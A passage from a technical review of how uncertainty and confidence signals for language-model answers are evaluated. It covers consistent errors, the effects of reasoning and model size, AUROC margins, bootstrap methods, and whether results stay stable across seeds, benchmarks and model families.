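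Instruction tuning lowered entropy, and in the largest models entropy fell below the log loss. A difference in entropy between tuned models of different sizes may therefore come from their tuning rather than their size. Tuning could explain the low entropy of Gamal Eldin's 70B model, for example. An entropy threshold set on one model size needs to be checked on another, even within a model family.

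### A fair comparison

To find out whether size itself improves a signal, an evaluator should start with models from one family, which share much of their training data and methods. The models should answer the same problems with the same prompt and token limit. If any model gives no usable response to a problem, the evaluator should exclude that problem for all of them and report how many problems were excluded.

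Accuracy still has to be matched. An evaluator can do this by sampling each model 16 times per problem and drawing equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the small model solves a problem in 5 of 16 attempts and the large one in 12, drawing four right and four wrong answers from each makes both 50% accurate. Two models that always state 90% confidence would then both have an ECE of 0.40, so any difference in ECE must come from the models' stated confidence. Within-problem AUROC doesn't require equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but both models must still be tested on the same problems.

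This comparison uses only problems that both models sometimes solve and sometimes fail. A 0.5B and a 70B model may share very few such problems, so the comparison works best for models of similar size. The matched ECE also doesn't describe calibration in actual use, where the larger model's higher accuracy affects calibration.

None of the studies above did all of this, but some of their results allow comparisons between models of similar accuracy. In Shen's results on ARC, three models were 73% to 76% accurate. Their AUROCs were 0.554 for Qwen2.5 3B, 0.544 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B. Two others were about 88% accurate, with AUROCs of 0.579 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.509 for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models did no better in either group, although these comparisons mix family with size. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the 70B model was overconfident by 18.5 points on LifeEval and the 8B model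 by 11.5, at fairly similar accuracy. Higher accuracy may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of size, but the Mistral results on MedQA suggest that it doesn't explain all of it.

### Guessing instead of declining to answer

The developers of most frontier models don't publish their sizes, and recent comparisons more often measure whether a model declines to answer than how confident it says it is. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

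Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 400, a user would get 240 wrong answers and 160 refusals at a rate of 60%, but only 20 wrong answers and 380 refusals at a rate of 5%.

However, the rate measures abstention, not stated probability. A model that declines most of the questions it can't answer may still state 95% confidence in every answer it gives, right or wrong. Another may guess often but state a well-calibrated 30% confidence in those guesses. The rate also doesn't penalize a model for declining questions it would have answered correctly, so a model that declined every question would have a perfect score of 0%.

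## Testing for confident errors

Agreement and answer entropy miss any error that a model repeats in every sample. Token entropy is usually low for such errors too, and the model may well state 95% confidence, just as it might for a right answer.

Averages hide confident errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They scored each answer's consistency from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the model's answers to three variants of the question, such as paraphrases. Answers that scored at least 0.8 were wrong 5.8% of the time, and the rest were wrong 33.7% of the time, so consistency does help predict whether an answer is right. But nine in ten answers scored that high, and they included 60% of all the errors. In 78% of these high-scoring errors, the model gave the same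 wrong answer to every variant.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because each question is counted about 29 times, across models and types of variant, so the 2,014 errors come from far fewer questions. Four answers are also a weak test of consistency. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time will give it four times in a row in 66% of cases.

### Detecting errors that never vary

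Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a stricter definition, counting an error as consistent if the model's answer at temperature 0 was wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on SciQ (science questions) and TriviaQA. For each model and benchmark, they built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one with only consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent errors.

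For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.882 on inconsistent errors and 0.461 on consistent ones. The table gives the range over all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Mean token log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
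| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, combined with a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy mostly follows from the definition. An error with zero entropy can at best tie with a right answer. If 92% of the right answers also have zero entropy, the ties count half and the AUROC is 0.46. (Tan and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten samples, so a few consistent errors may have shown some spread, which could explain the values above 0.5.)

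The other rows are more informative, because those signals don't depend on repeated samples. Mean token log-probability was close to chance in several combinations, which counts against token-level scores in general. The classifier did best, but it needs graded answers for training. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other, its AUROC on consistent errors was only 0.69 to 0.79.

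They didn't test confidence stated as a number. There is little reason to expect it to solve the problem, since Kumaran found that it is better at predicting whether a model will stand by its answer than whether the answer is right.

### Asking a second model

A second model helps detect consistent errors if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, adding the activations of Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.879. The best mixture gave 85% of the weight to the larger model, so much of the gain may come from that model's ability to answer the questions correctly. But Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, still raised the AUROC to 0.845, which suggests that using a different model family also helps.

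Models that agree can still both be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) looked at graduate-level science questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. Each comparison covers only 12 to 15 questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this overlap is greater between models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size.

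These results are compatible with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues report, because they counted how often the second model repeats an error at all, while Ding considered only questions that both models got wrong. A second model, preferably from another developer, can therefore catch many consistent errors, but the errors it misses will often be ones the two models share.

### Do larger models make fewer consistent errors?

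Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, inconsistent errors fell markedly as models got larger, while consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that holds generally, the share of errors that go undetected will grow with model size.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check using 22,267 factual questions. It counts an error as confident if the geometric mean probability of the answer's tokens was at least 95%. From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 43.4%, but confident errors rose too, from 7.9% to 9.3% of all questions. Confident right answers rose faster, so the error rate among confident answers fell from 26% to 23%. Confidence and consistency overlap here but are not the same, since the tuned models repeated 68.4% of their confident errors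 identically in all ten further samples.

Ding's main experiment gave a similar result. Its 53 participants, all on a graduate course, drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. Ding called a question confidently wrong if, for every participant who ran it, at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right. On GPQA-Diamond, 9% of questions were confidently wrong for GPT-4.1 nano, 11% to 15% for GPT-4.1 mini with a plain prompt, and 28% for the full GPT-4.1. The full model was more consistent than mini, but its majority answers were no more accurate (48% versus 52% for mini). In a small test of three Claude models, the error rate among high-agreement answers was 43% for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7, with no steady trend.

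Mistakes in the answer key may also keep the count from falling. If the key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the right answer appears to make the same error every time, and better models will do so more often. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the six of 198 GPQA problems on which four models all gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. Two of the six answers were right but in a different format from the key, and in a third the models gave an energy per mole where the key gave it per gram. Tan and colleagues compared 300 grades with human annotation and found one disagreement, but this mainly tests the grader, not the key.

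Post-training may matter more than model size. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that confident errors rose from at most 0.5% of questions to between 2.5% and 9.3%. The size of the increase is uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, it was 35-fold in the main comparison but 10-fold in a second one that examined the effect of prompt format. They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after tuning. However, they describe the repeated sampling used to measure semantic entropy only for confident errors, so the 0.51 may not apply to wrong answers in general.

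### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning could make wrong answers either more varied or more alike. Althoubi tested this by comparing Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with themselves, with reasoning switched on and off. The measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from a model's samples for one problem are the same:

C = Σ n(a) × [n(a) − 1] / (n × [n − 1])

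Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, n(a) is the number of times the wrong answer a appears, and the sum is over the distinct wrong answers. Suppose that of eight samples, two give the right answer, four give one wrong answer, and two give another. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 14/30, or 0.47. Six identical wrong answers would give 1. Six different ones would give 0, and the right answer would then win a vote with only two of the eight samples.

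The table shows the average index over problems with at least two wrong answers. It also shows the share of problems the model mostly failed, meaning fewer than half of its eight samples were right.

| Benchmark | Size | Collision index, on | Collision index, off | Mostly failed, on | Mostly failed, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
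| AIME | 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons, and the average share of mostly failed problems fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

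With reasoning on, the model fails on fewer and harder problems, and those might be the ones with a tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi compared only problems with at least two wrong answers both with reasoning on and with it off. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such problems, and the index was higher with reasoning on in all nine. Individual comparisons are much less certain. On MATH-500, only 25 problems counted for the 8B model with reasoning on, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.29. On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for both model sizes exclude zero. The evidence is also limited to two models from one family.

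Multiplying the index by the share of mostly failed problems roughly measures how common concentrated failures are. The product is lower with reasoning on in every row. For the 8B model on MATH-500, for example, it is 0.017 with reasoning on and 0.043 with it off. Reasoning probably leaves fewer consistent errors, but those that remain are harder to catch. Accordingly, the AUROC of agreement was somewhat lower with reasoning on, at 0.918 compared with 0.952 with it off for the same model and benchmark.

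In the table, the 32B model had a lower collision index than the 8B model in eight of ten comparisons within the same mode. In eight of the ten, there were also fewer problems that the larger model mostly failed. Tan and colleagues' counts would suggest the opposite. The type of question may explain the difference, since a larger model can work out an answer in mathematics but can't derive a fact that it learned wrongly. The claim that consistent errors don't decrease with model size is therefore plausible for factual recall, but it doesn't hold for every task.

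### Certainty at the end of a trace

Reasoning also affects the probability of the final answer token. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models answer the MMLU questions both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. The average probability of the chosen option rose with reasoning in every model, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones.

Part of that difference arises because confidence in wrong answers starts lower, say at 60% rather than 90%, and so has more room to rise. Reasoning also corrects some errors, so the wrong answers with and without reasoning come from different sets of questions. To address this second problem, Fu, Conde and colleagues looked at questions where the model chose the same option with and without reasoning. On these, ECE rose with reasoning in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B but only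 from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Across all questions, it rose in five of the seven.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that, in models that handle images and text, the probability of the final answer rose over the course of the trace at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. This result and the previous one fit Kumaran's suggestion that a reasoning model has little uncertainty left when it produces the answer letter. Low entropy at the answer token after a long trace is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that reasoning can improve stated confidence, because the model reports that confidence separately, using the trace as evidence.

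### What models learn from their own mistakes

Training a model on its own record of right and wrong answers could in principle teach it which of its confident answers are false. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) describes training ten small models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering and without any reasoning. It defines accuracy as the probability of the correct option, and output consistency as 1 minus the entropy over the options, scaled so that an even spread gives 0. A model that puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the other three has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88.

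Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. But on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high on many questions that it reliably got wrong, and never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

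When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic with questions about science or medicine, the models' confidence also switched from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency. In general, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

With limited information, a sensible predictor will give some wrong answers a high probability of being right. Suppose a model is right on 85% of the questions where it strongly favours one option, and nothing in its activations distinguishes the other 15%. The best prediction is then 85% for all of them, including the errors. Only familiarity with similar questions can lower the prediction for the errors specifically.

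*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the same tendency with accuracy held at zero, using 1,149 trivia questions on which all 16 of a model's sampled answers were wrong. The model's trained confidence averaged 0.41 when the most common wrong answer made up at most a fifth of the samples, and 0.59 when it made up 60% to 80%. The overall rank correlation between confidence and the share of samples giving that answer was a modest 0.24, and only 29 questions were in the 60% to 80% group.

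### Scattered answers that are all right

The opposite failure occurs when a question has several valid answers. Suppose a model answers two questions 20 times each. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, it says acetaminophen 18 times and gives one wrong answer twice. Asked to name an over-the-counter headache drug, it says ibuprofen 12 times, acetaminophen six times and gives one wrong answer twice. The model is right 18 times on each question, but agreement falls from 0.90 on the first to 0.60 on the second, and answer entropy rises from 0.47 to 1.30 bits.

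This example is adapted from Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. They built a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8% | 45.2% |
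| Confidence from agreement | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |

The entropy and agreement scores fell while accuracy rose. Stated confidence hardly changed and was far too high throughout. Confidence from agreement dropped more for the larger model, by 15.4 points compared with 5.6 for the 8B version. Wang, Ni and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned more of the valid answers and so alternates between them.

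Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of relying on the most common one. This improved calibration on mixed sets of questions. But the sum can also be high when a model divides its probability between one right and one wrong answer, so summing loses some of the information that makes spread useful. Where possible, it is safer to word the question so that only one answer is right.

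### Reporting the two kinds of error separately

An evaluator can test for all this by splitting the wrong answers into consistent and inconsistent ones, and computing an AUROC for each group against the same right answers. The overall AUROC is then a weighted average:

AUROC = w × AUROC(consistent) + (1 − w) × AUROC(inconsistent)

Here w is the share of errors that are consistent. In Tan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.445 on consistent errors and 0.912 on inconsistent ones. The model's own true-or-false judgement had AUROCs of 0.748 and 0.837. If 20% of the errors were consistent, both signals would have an overall AUROC of 0.82, so that figure alone would not distinguish them. If 60% were consistent, semantic entropy would drop to 0.63 and the judgement only to 0.78.

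The split depends on how the evaluator samples. *HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty errors at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 95% at temperature 1. The chance that 15 samples all give that answer is 46%. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 99.7%, and the chance that all 15 samples give it rises to 96%. The evaluator should therefore sample at the temperature the system will use, and report the temperature and the number of samples. As when sorting problems by difficulty, the evaluator should label the errors with one set of samples and score the signal on another.

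Before computing anything, evaluators should read the consistent errors and remove those where the answer key or the grader is wrong. They should group questions with several valid answers separately and measure how many right answers the signal rejects in that group.

The test also needs enough errors. Zhang and colleagues recommend grading a small sample before relying on consistency in a new field, but only 8.7% of the answers in their data were wrong. At that rate, 300 graded questions would contain about 26 errors, 16 of them consistent, and an AUROC computed from 16 errors has a margin of error of at least 0.1.

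## Testing stability across random seeds and benchmarks

If an evaluator measures an AUROC of 0.75 for token entropy, a second measurement will give a somewhat different figure. The size of the difference depends on what changed, such as the random draws, the problems or the model. A stability test changes these one at a time.

### What a rerun repeats

The cheapest test is to run the same evaluation again with new sampling seeds, but this checks only one of seven sources of variation.

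| Source of variation | Does a rerun with new seeds test it? | What does test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | Yes | Several complete runs |
| Choice of problems | No | A bootstrap over problems, or new problems |
| Prompt | No | Several prompts with the same meaning |
| Temperature | No | A run at each temperature the system may use |
| Answer extraction | No | A second extraction program on the same traces |
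| Benchmark | No | Whole benchmarks kept out of development |
| Model family | No | A rule fitted on one family and tested on another |

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how evaluation setup affects accuracy in mathematics, using nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Switching to a different computer cluster moved it by up to 8 points on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, even after averaging over seeds. They also compared two evaluation packages, which can differ in their prompt templates and answer extraction. One model scored 26.6% with both, while another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. That gap is little more than one problem, and with three seeds it may be due to chance.

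AUROC can shift for the same reasons, because it depends on which answers are right. Temperature can also change entropy directly, so an entropy threshold applies only at the temperature it was set for. The 80–20 split between two tokens described at the start has an entropy of 0.72 bits at temperature 1, but only 0.32 bits at temperature 0.5 if the software reports the adjusted probabilities.

The earlier finding from Xia and colleagues that rewording a prompt barely changes most confidence scores doesn't cover prompts that change the answers themselves.

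### How little a small benchmark settles

A formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC. With r right answers, w wrong answers and an AUROC of A, it is the square root of

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (r − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (w − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (r × w)

where

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random right answers both score higher than one random wrong answer, and Q₂ approximates the chance that one random right answer scores higher than two random wrong ones. Both approximations assume that the scores follow a particular distribution, so they are less reliable for a signal with many ties, such as stated confidence.

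For an AUROC of 0.70 with 30 right and 30 wrong answers, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. The standard error is 0.068, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±0.13. The table gives the margin for other numbers of answers at the same AUROC.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | ±0.22 |
| 30 | 30 | ±0.13 |
| 480 | 20 | ±0.10 |
| 139 | 59 | ±0.07 |
| 300 | 300 | ±0.04 |

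In the first row, a model is 80% accurate on a 30-problem competition, and the AUROC interval runs from 0.48 to 0.92, so the signal could be useless or excellent. The third row is MATH-500 at 96% accuracy, about what current small reasoning models achieve. Its 500 problems give a less precise AUROC than the 198 problems of GPQA-Diamond at 70% accuracy (fourth row), because precision depends mostly on the number of correct or incorrect answers, whichever is smaller. As models improve, an old benchmark therefore becomes less useful for testing error signals, even if its accuracy figures remain precise.

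### Several samples of the same problem

Sampling each problem eight times gives eight times as many answers, but the formula assumes that the answers are independent, and answers to the same problem usually aren't. For example, if the model makes the same error every time, the chance selection of that one problem adds eight confident wrong answers.

A cluster bootstrap handles this by treating each problem, with all its samples, as one unit:

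1. From a benchmark of N problems, draw N problems at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some problems will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Each time a problem comes up, include all its samples.
3. Compute the AUROC of the resulting set.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the AUROCs.

Althoubi used this method for the AUROC of agreement, with eight samples per problem. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, the AUROC was 0.742, with an interval from 0.686 to 0.796 (about ±0.055). The Hanley–McNeil formula would give ±0.068 for one sample from each of the 198 problems, and ±0.024 if all of the nearly 1,600 samples were independent. The extra samples therefore narrowed the interval slightly, but far less than independent samples would have. On MMLU-Pro the interval was wider (0.665 to 0.794), despite the larger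 set of 300 problems, because the model made fewer errors there.

The same resampling works for within-problem AUROC, but the precision then depends on how many problems have both right and wrong answers. In both cases, resampling can't account for kinds of problem missing from the benchmark, and the intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only a few dozen problems.

### What more reruns can buy

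Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, worked out how far repeated runs can improve the precision of an accuracy score. If each of N problems gets R runs, the variance of the score is

variance = (B + W/R) / N

B measures how much the model's success rate varies between problems, and W measures how much its results vary between runs of the same problem. Adding problems reduces the contributions of both B and W to the overall uncertainty, but increasing R, the number of runs per problem, reduces only the W/R term.

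Suppose the variance between problems, B, is 0.15 and the variance between runs on the same problem, W, is 0.05. One run on 100 problems then has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. Ten runs on those problems reduce it to 3.9 points, and even an infinite number would leave it at about 3.9. One run on 200 problems reduces it to 3.2 points.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all passed or all failed 80% of the time, so even unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by just 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Treating the five runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for estimating performance on new problems. When they used a bootstrap that resampled the problems and then the runs within each problem, 12 of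 the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

Reruns would probably help more at the higher temperatures common for reasoning models, since this study used 0.3. They also help more when an evaluator compares two systems on the same problems, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the remaining noise from sampling answers is typically greater than the noise from the choice of questions. An evaluator who compares two signals should likewise redraw the same problems for both and compute the difference in AUROC each time, rather than check whether two separate intervals overlap, which doesn't cancel the shared variation.

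### When only the sampling seed changes

Most of the evidence on seeds concerns accuracy. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. If the answers to different problems are independent, the standard deviation on a 30-problem benchmark can't exceed 9.1 points, so the upper figure more likely describes the gap between the best and worst seeds. In their final results, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten seeds, and 84.9% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three seeds.

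Noise this large can produce results that don't replicate. The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10% to 15% over that DeepSeek model on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement when they repeated the tests with several seeds. They recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks.

In newer studies, too, the noise depends strongly on the size of the benchmark. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) repeated each evaluation eight times and reported standard deviations below 5% on AIME, below 2% on GPQA and below 0.5% on the other benchmarks. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the standard deviation of average accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 1.8 points with 16 samples per problem to 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. Taking more samples does not, however, reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 30 problems.

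Seeds can also change which problems an evaluator can use. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-1.7B with three seeds and eight samples per problem. Average accuracy across four competitions was steady, at 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%. On HMMT 2025, one of the four, the model solved 14 of the 30 problems at least once with the first seed, 10 with the second and 15 with the third. The number of problems usable for within-problem AUROC could therefore change by half between runs.

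In contrast, *DERELAB* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of stability across seeds. It tested models on reasoning with rules that have exceptions. Over 20 seeded draws, the ranking did not change and the intraclass correlation was 0.949, meaning that about 95% of the variation in accuracy came from stable differences between models and test conditions. However, this correlation is high whenever the models differ a lot. If their accuracies had a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.949 would still allow seed noise with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, enough to reorder two models with similar accuracy.

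*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each combination of model, prompting strategy and task 30 times. On a question-answering benchmark, the best strategy beat a close competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so comparing a single run of each would pick the worse strategy almost a quarter of the time. It also reports that differences between whole runs explained only about 1% of the variation in item scores. Both can be true because item scores vary mostly with the question and the system, but a small difference between runs can change which of two similar systems scores higher overall.

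Potatmitis and colleagues found that the spread was about as wide at temperature 0 as at 0.7 in the cases they checked. Commercial services rarely guarantee the same output for the same request, so an evaluator can't assume that temperature 0 or a fixed seed makes a result reproducible.

### Seeds and the signal itself

There is less direct evidence on how much a signal's AUROC changes between runs, and some of it concerns a different kind of seed. *SpanUQ* (2026) trained a small network to separate passages of high and low uncertainty, using five training seeds for each language model. Average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93, with a standard deviation of at most 0.017. The seeds changed only the network's training. The language model didn't write new passages for each seed, so the result doesn't show how the network would perform on another set of traces.

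*LLM Router* (2026) describes systems that predict which model will answer a query correctly. One had an AUROC of 0.852 with a standard deviation of 0.0014 over ten training seeds. That standard deviation measures the stability of training, so the paper also gives a bootstrap over queries to measure uncertainty from the choice of test queries. Reporting "0.852 ± 0.001" as a confidence interval would greatly overstate the precision.

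Stated confidence has an extra source of noise because the model samples the number as text. Fan and colleagues show that this sampling raises the expected Brier score by exactly the variance of the number. Suppose that after the same trace, a model states 90% confidence half of the time and 70% the other half. The variance is 0.01, so the expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if the model always stated 80%. An evaluator can measure this noise by keeping the trace fixed and asking for the confidence several times. Resampling the whole trace would mix the noise with changes in the answer.

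### The same signal on another benchmark

Switching benchmarks can change a signal's AUROC far more than switching seeds. Althoubi computed the entropy of the answer tokens for eight models on five benchmarks. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, the AUROC of this entropy was 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME, so lower entropy seemed to go with wrong answers on MATH-500 and right answers on AIME.

The MATH-500 AUROC is uncertain because the model was wrong only about 4% of the time. Counting each problem as a single answer, the Hanley–McNeil margins are about ±0.14 on MATH-500 and ±0.10 on AIME. A true AUROC of 0.5 on MATH-500 is therefore possible, but the gap of 0.41 between the benchmarks has a margin of only about ±0.17 and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap may partly reflect how the software handled responses without a readable answer. These made up about a third of the model's errors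 on AIME, and the AUROC depends on what entropy the software assigned to them.

Results for the other models are also mixed. On MATH-500, answer-token entropy was better than chance for all four Qwen3 configurations (AUROC 0.586 to 0.618) and worse than chance for the Gemma and Olmo models (0.389 to 0.478). Yet the two Olmo models had the highest average AUROCs over all five benchmarks, 0.598 and 0.621. Entropy over the eight sampled answers was much more dependable, with averages between 0.828 and 0.879 and no result below 0.599 for any model or benchmark.

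Ou and colleagues found similar changes for mean token entropy when Qwen3-1.7B answered without reasoning. AUROC was 0.694 on TriviaQA, 0.552 on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 0.376 on GSM8K. Judging by the other reported scores, the model solved only about 2% of the GSM8K problems, so the GSM8K AUROC depends on a few lucky or easy cases.

The order of the signals changes too. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) ranked 46 uncertainty scores by AUROC for three models on four datasets. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. When the dataset changed but the model stayed the same, tau averaged 0.09 to 0.13, so two scores kept their order only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the model changed but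 the dataset stayed the same, tau was between 0.30 and 0.71.

The datasets counted different things as errors, which probably explains some of the reshuffling. One tested whether a response stuck to a supplied document, another whether a short answer was correct, and another whether the model refused to answer questions about things that don't exist. The models were also old and small, from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Still, an evaluator has little reason to expect the best score on one task to be the best on another. The worst scores were easier to predict. One method, based on how unusual a response's internal activations are, was among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations.

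Small differences in rank can come from how AUROC is averaged. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compares the AUROC of all test answers pooled together with the average AUROC over separate parts of the test set. The best type of method was the same either way on six of seven datasets, but some close pairs of methods swapped places over differences of about 0.001. The paper's intervals were especially wide on a dataset with only 30 queries.

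### The same rule on another model

Althoubi also combined six signals into a single rule by fitting a weight for each on MATH-500. The signals were agreement, trace length, a count of hedging words, answer-token entropy, answer-token log-probability and a classifier trained on internal activations. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on answer-token log-probability changed sign between modes, from −0.176 with reasoning on to +0.129 with reasoning off. For Qwen3-32B, it was negative in both modes (−0.379 with reasoning on and −0.080 with reasoning off).

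The rule also includes agreement and other signals, so the weight on log-probability describes what log-probability adds among answers that match on those signals. A negative weight therefore doesn't show that higher log-probability, taken alone, predicts a wrong answer. Althoubi fitted each rule once and gives no intervals for the weights. But the weight was negative in all four configurations with reasoning and positive in three of the four without it, so an evaluator shouldn't reuse a fitted rule after switching reasoning on or off.

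Althoubi then fitted the rule on one model family and tested it on another, using the four benchmarks held out from fitting. Each cell below gives ECE first and AUROC second.

| Fitted on | Tested on Gemma-3 | Tested on Olmo-3 | Tested on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.148, 0.819 | 0.343, 0.837 | 0.142, 0.728 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.264, 0.813 | 0.097, 0.870 | 0.152, 0.843 |
| Qwen3 | 0.189, 0.806 | 0.097, 0.864 | 0.099, 0.843 |

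The rule fitted on Gemma-3 ranked Olmo-3's answers nearly as well as Olmo-3's own rule did, but its ECE was 0.343 compared with 0.097. A threshold such as "accept above 80%" would therefore have a very different error rate on Olmo-3 than on Gemma-3. The rule fitted on Qwen3 transferred to Olmo-3 with no loss of calibration, so an evaluator who tested only that pair would be too optimistic about transfer.

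Combining the six signals was also less useful on the four benchmarks not used for fitting, where the combined rule's average AUROC was 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone. The difference ranged from −0.039 to +0.030, and the rule did worse than agreement for five of the eight models. Over all five benchmarks, including the one used for fitting, its average AUROC was 0.0118 higher than agreement's, and it did better for six models.

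Althoubi used a single seed, which still gave eight different random draws per problem, so the study captures some sampling noise. But each problem's agreement and answer entropy come from only one set of eight draws, so we can't tell how much the weights or the table above would change in a complete rerun.

The stability of an uncertainty measure may depend on the model. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) tested uncertainty measures for models that grade students' work and found that the measures least affected by resampling differed between models. A team that switches models therefore has to repeat the seed test.

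### The recommended design

These findings suggest the following order of work.

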